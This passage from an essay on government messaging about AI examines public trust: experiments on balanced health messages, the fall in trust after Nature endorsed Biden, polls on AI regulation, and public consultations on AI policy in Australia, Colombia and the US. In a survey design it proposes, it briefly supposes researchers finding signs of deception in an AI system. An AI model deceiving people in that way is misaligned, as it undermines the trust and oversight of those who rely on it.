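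This finding agrees with the BSE inquiry's criticism of ministers who called beef safe. It suggests that a ministry gains little by announcing that AI is under control without describing the controls. But the experiment did not test vague warnings, so it can't show whether a minister who hints at unspecified dangers loses trust in the same way. Vaccines had also been through trials, which gave officials specific drawbacks to disclose. Officials may have nothing so specific to disclose about a future AI system.

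Another British experiment, from April 2021, compared a message written to persuade people to have a Covid-19 vaccine with one that set out the evidence for and against. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people trusted the balanced message no less than the persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine trusted it slightly more. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results. Nuclear power is more like AI than vaccination is, because citizens mainly decide about it through politics. These results favour the view that official information should be balanced, though the gain in trust was small.

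Attempts at balance can also exaggerate doubt. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of a change the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made to its vaccine messages in 2025. The researchers found that even subtle changes in wording affected how people saw both the vaccines and the authorities. According to LISAvienna, they concluded that the current messages mainly created unwarranted doubt and undermined trust, and they urged officials to present any uncertainty in the context of the research as a whole.

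The advice to admit doubt applies only to doubt that the evidence supports. A government could lose trust by casting doubt on a well-documented failure because it doesn't want to regulate AI, or on a well-documented success because it wants stricter rules.

### When a trusted body takes a political side

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Floyd Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

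Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16. Biden supporters hardly changed. Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. About 37 per cent of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

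Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had fully expected one. This matters for AI because people expect a president or party leader to take sides, but may not expect it of a testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If such a body joined a president's attacks on "doomers", or called supporters of faster development reckless, it would probably lose more trust than a politician would. Its opponents might then ignore even a well-founded warning about a dangerous system.

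The comparison is limited because *Nature* is a private journal and it backed a candidate, which official testing bodies rarely do. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for policies lost little or no credibility. A testing body that recommends compulsory safety tests may therefore lose much less credibility than one that appears to campaign for a party.

### How far people trust governments over AI

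Official messages about AI reach a US public more pessimistic than optimistic about the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Seventeen per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42 per cent expected a negative one. Almost two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

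People can want more AI regulation without trusting the government to provide it. FIRE cites a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly six in ten American adults believed the government would not regulate AI adequately. It also cites a 2024 Axios poll in which more people feared misinformation from politicians than from AI, foreign governments or social media. AI companies are not much more trusted. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did.

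These figures have more than one possible explanation. Someone may think the government has done too little because it underestimates AI, or because it is too close to AI companies. Neither answer shows whether that person would believe an official who said a particular system had passed or failed a test. Pollsters could find out by asking people how much they would believe the same test result from a ministry, a company and an independent laboratory.

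### Whether people who disagree go quiet

The experiments described so far measured what people believed or wanted, not whether they stopped speaking. Silence is harder to study, partly because people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to answer a survey.

The effects of official speech are also hard to separate from the effects of official funding decisions. Since 2025 the US government has mocked warnings about AI and has cancelled research grants on other subjects. A publicly funded researcher who now avoids the phrase "loss of control" may do so because they dislike being called a doomer or because they fear for their next grant. The statements of fear in the Anthropic case are similarly hard to interpret, because the insults and the penalties came together. A survey can't separate the two causes if its only question is whether researchers have become more cautious.

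A better survey would describe a situation and vary the two causes independently. For example, it could ask researchers to imagine finding signs of deception in an AI system and say whether they would delay publishing. The invented figures below show how many out of 100 would delay.

| | Officials say nothing | Officials call such findings alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Grant is secure | 10 | 14 |
| Political appointees will soon review the grant | 30 | 50 |

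In this example, criticism alone silences four more people and the review alone silences 20 more. Together they silence 40 more, which is greater than the sum of their separate effects, because researchers facing a review take the criticism as a hint about its outcome. If real answers looked like this, the remedy would be to protect grants from political review, and officials could go on criticising research. If criticism also silenced many people with secure grants, there would be a much stronger case that promoting a view differs little from restricting its rivals. The survey should also include a case where the research result is reassuring and the government fears AI.

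Public comment may be low simply because few people know the government is asking for it. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how Australia, Colombia and the United States sought comments on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

| Country | Open for comment | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | June to August 2023 | 510 |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 |
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 |

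None of the three governments publicised its request widely. The American notice, about open-weights models, contained 52 detailed sub-questions for the public. Colombia's ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics.

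About a third of the individuals who answered the American request withheld their names, and this group strongly favoured open systems. Some may have feared an employer or an official, but many people simply prefer privacy online. The figure is most useful as a baseline, because it dates from before the grant cancellations of 2025. If a much larger share of researchers replied anonymously to a similar consultation today, that would suggest growing caution, but it would not show the cause.

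Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and no changes marked, although the ministry later said it had analysed the comments carefully and used them. The American report mentioned the comments but did not show how they influenced it. The verdict seems harsh on Australia, which held a town hall and several round tables, published a summary of what it had heard, and set up a temporary expert group in response to submissions.

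The defence of official advocacy depends on people being free to reply, and a consultation is one of the few occasions when a government promises to listen. But Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in which only 32 per cent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. People who expect to be ignored have little reason to answer 52 questions, even if they have nothing to fear from doing so.
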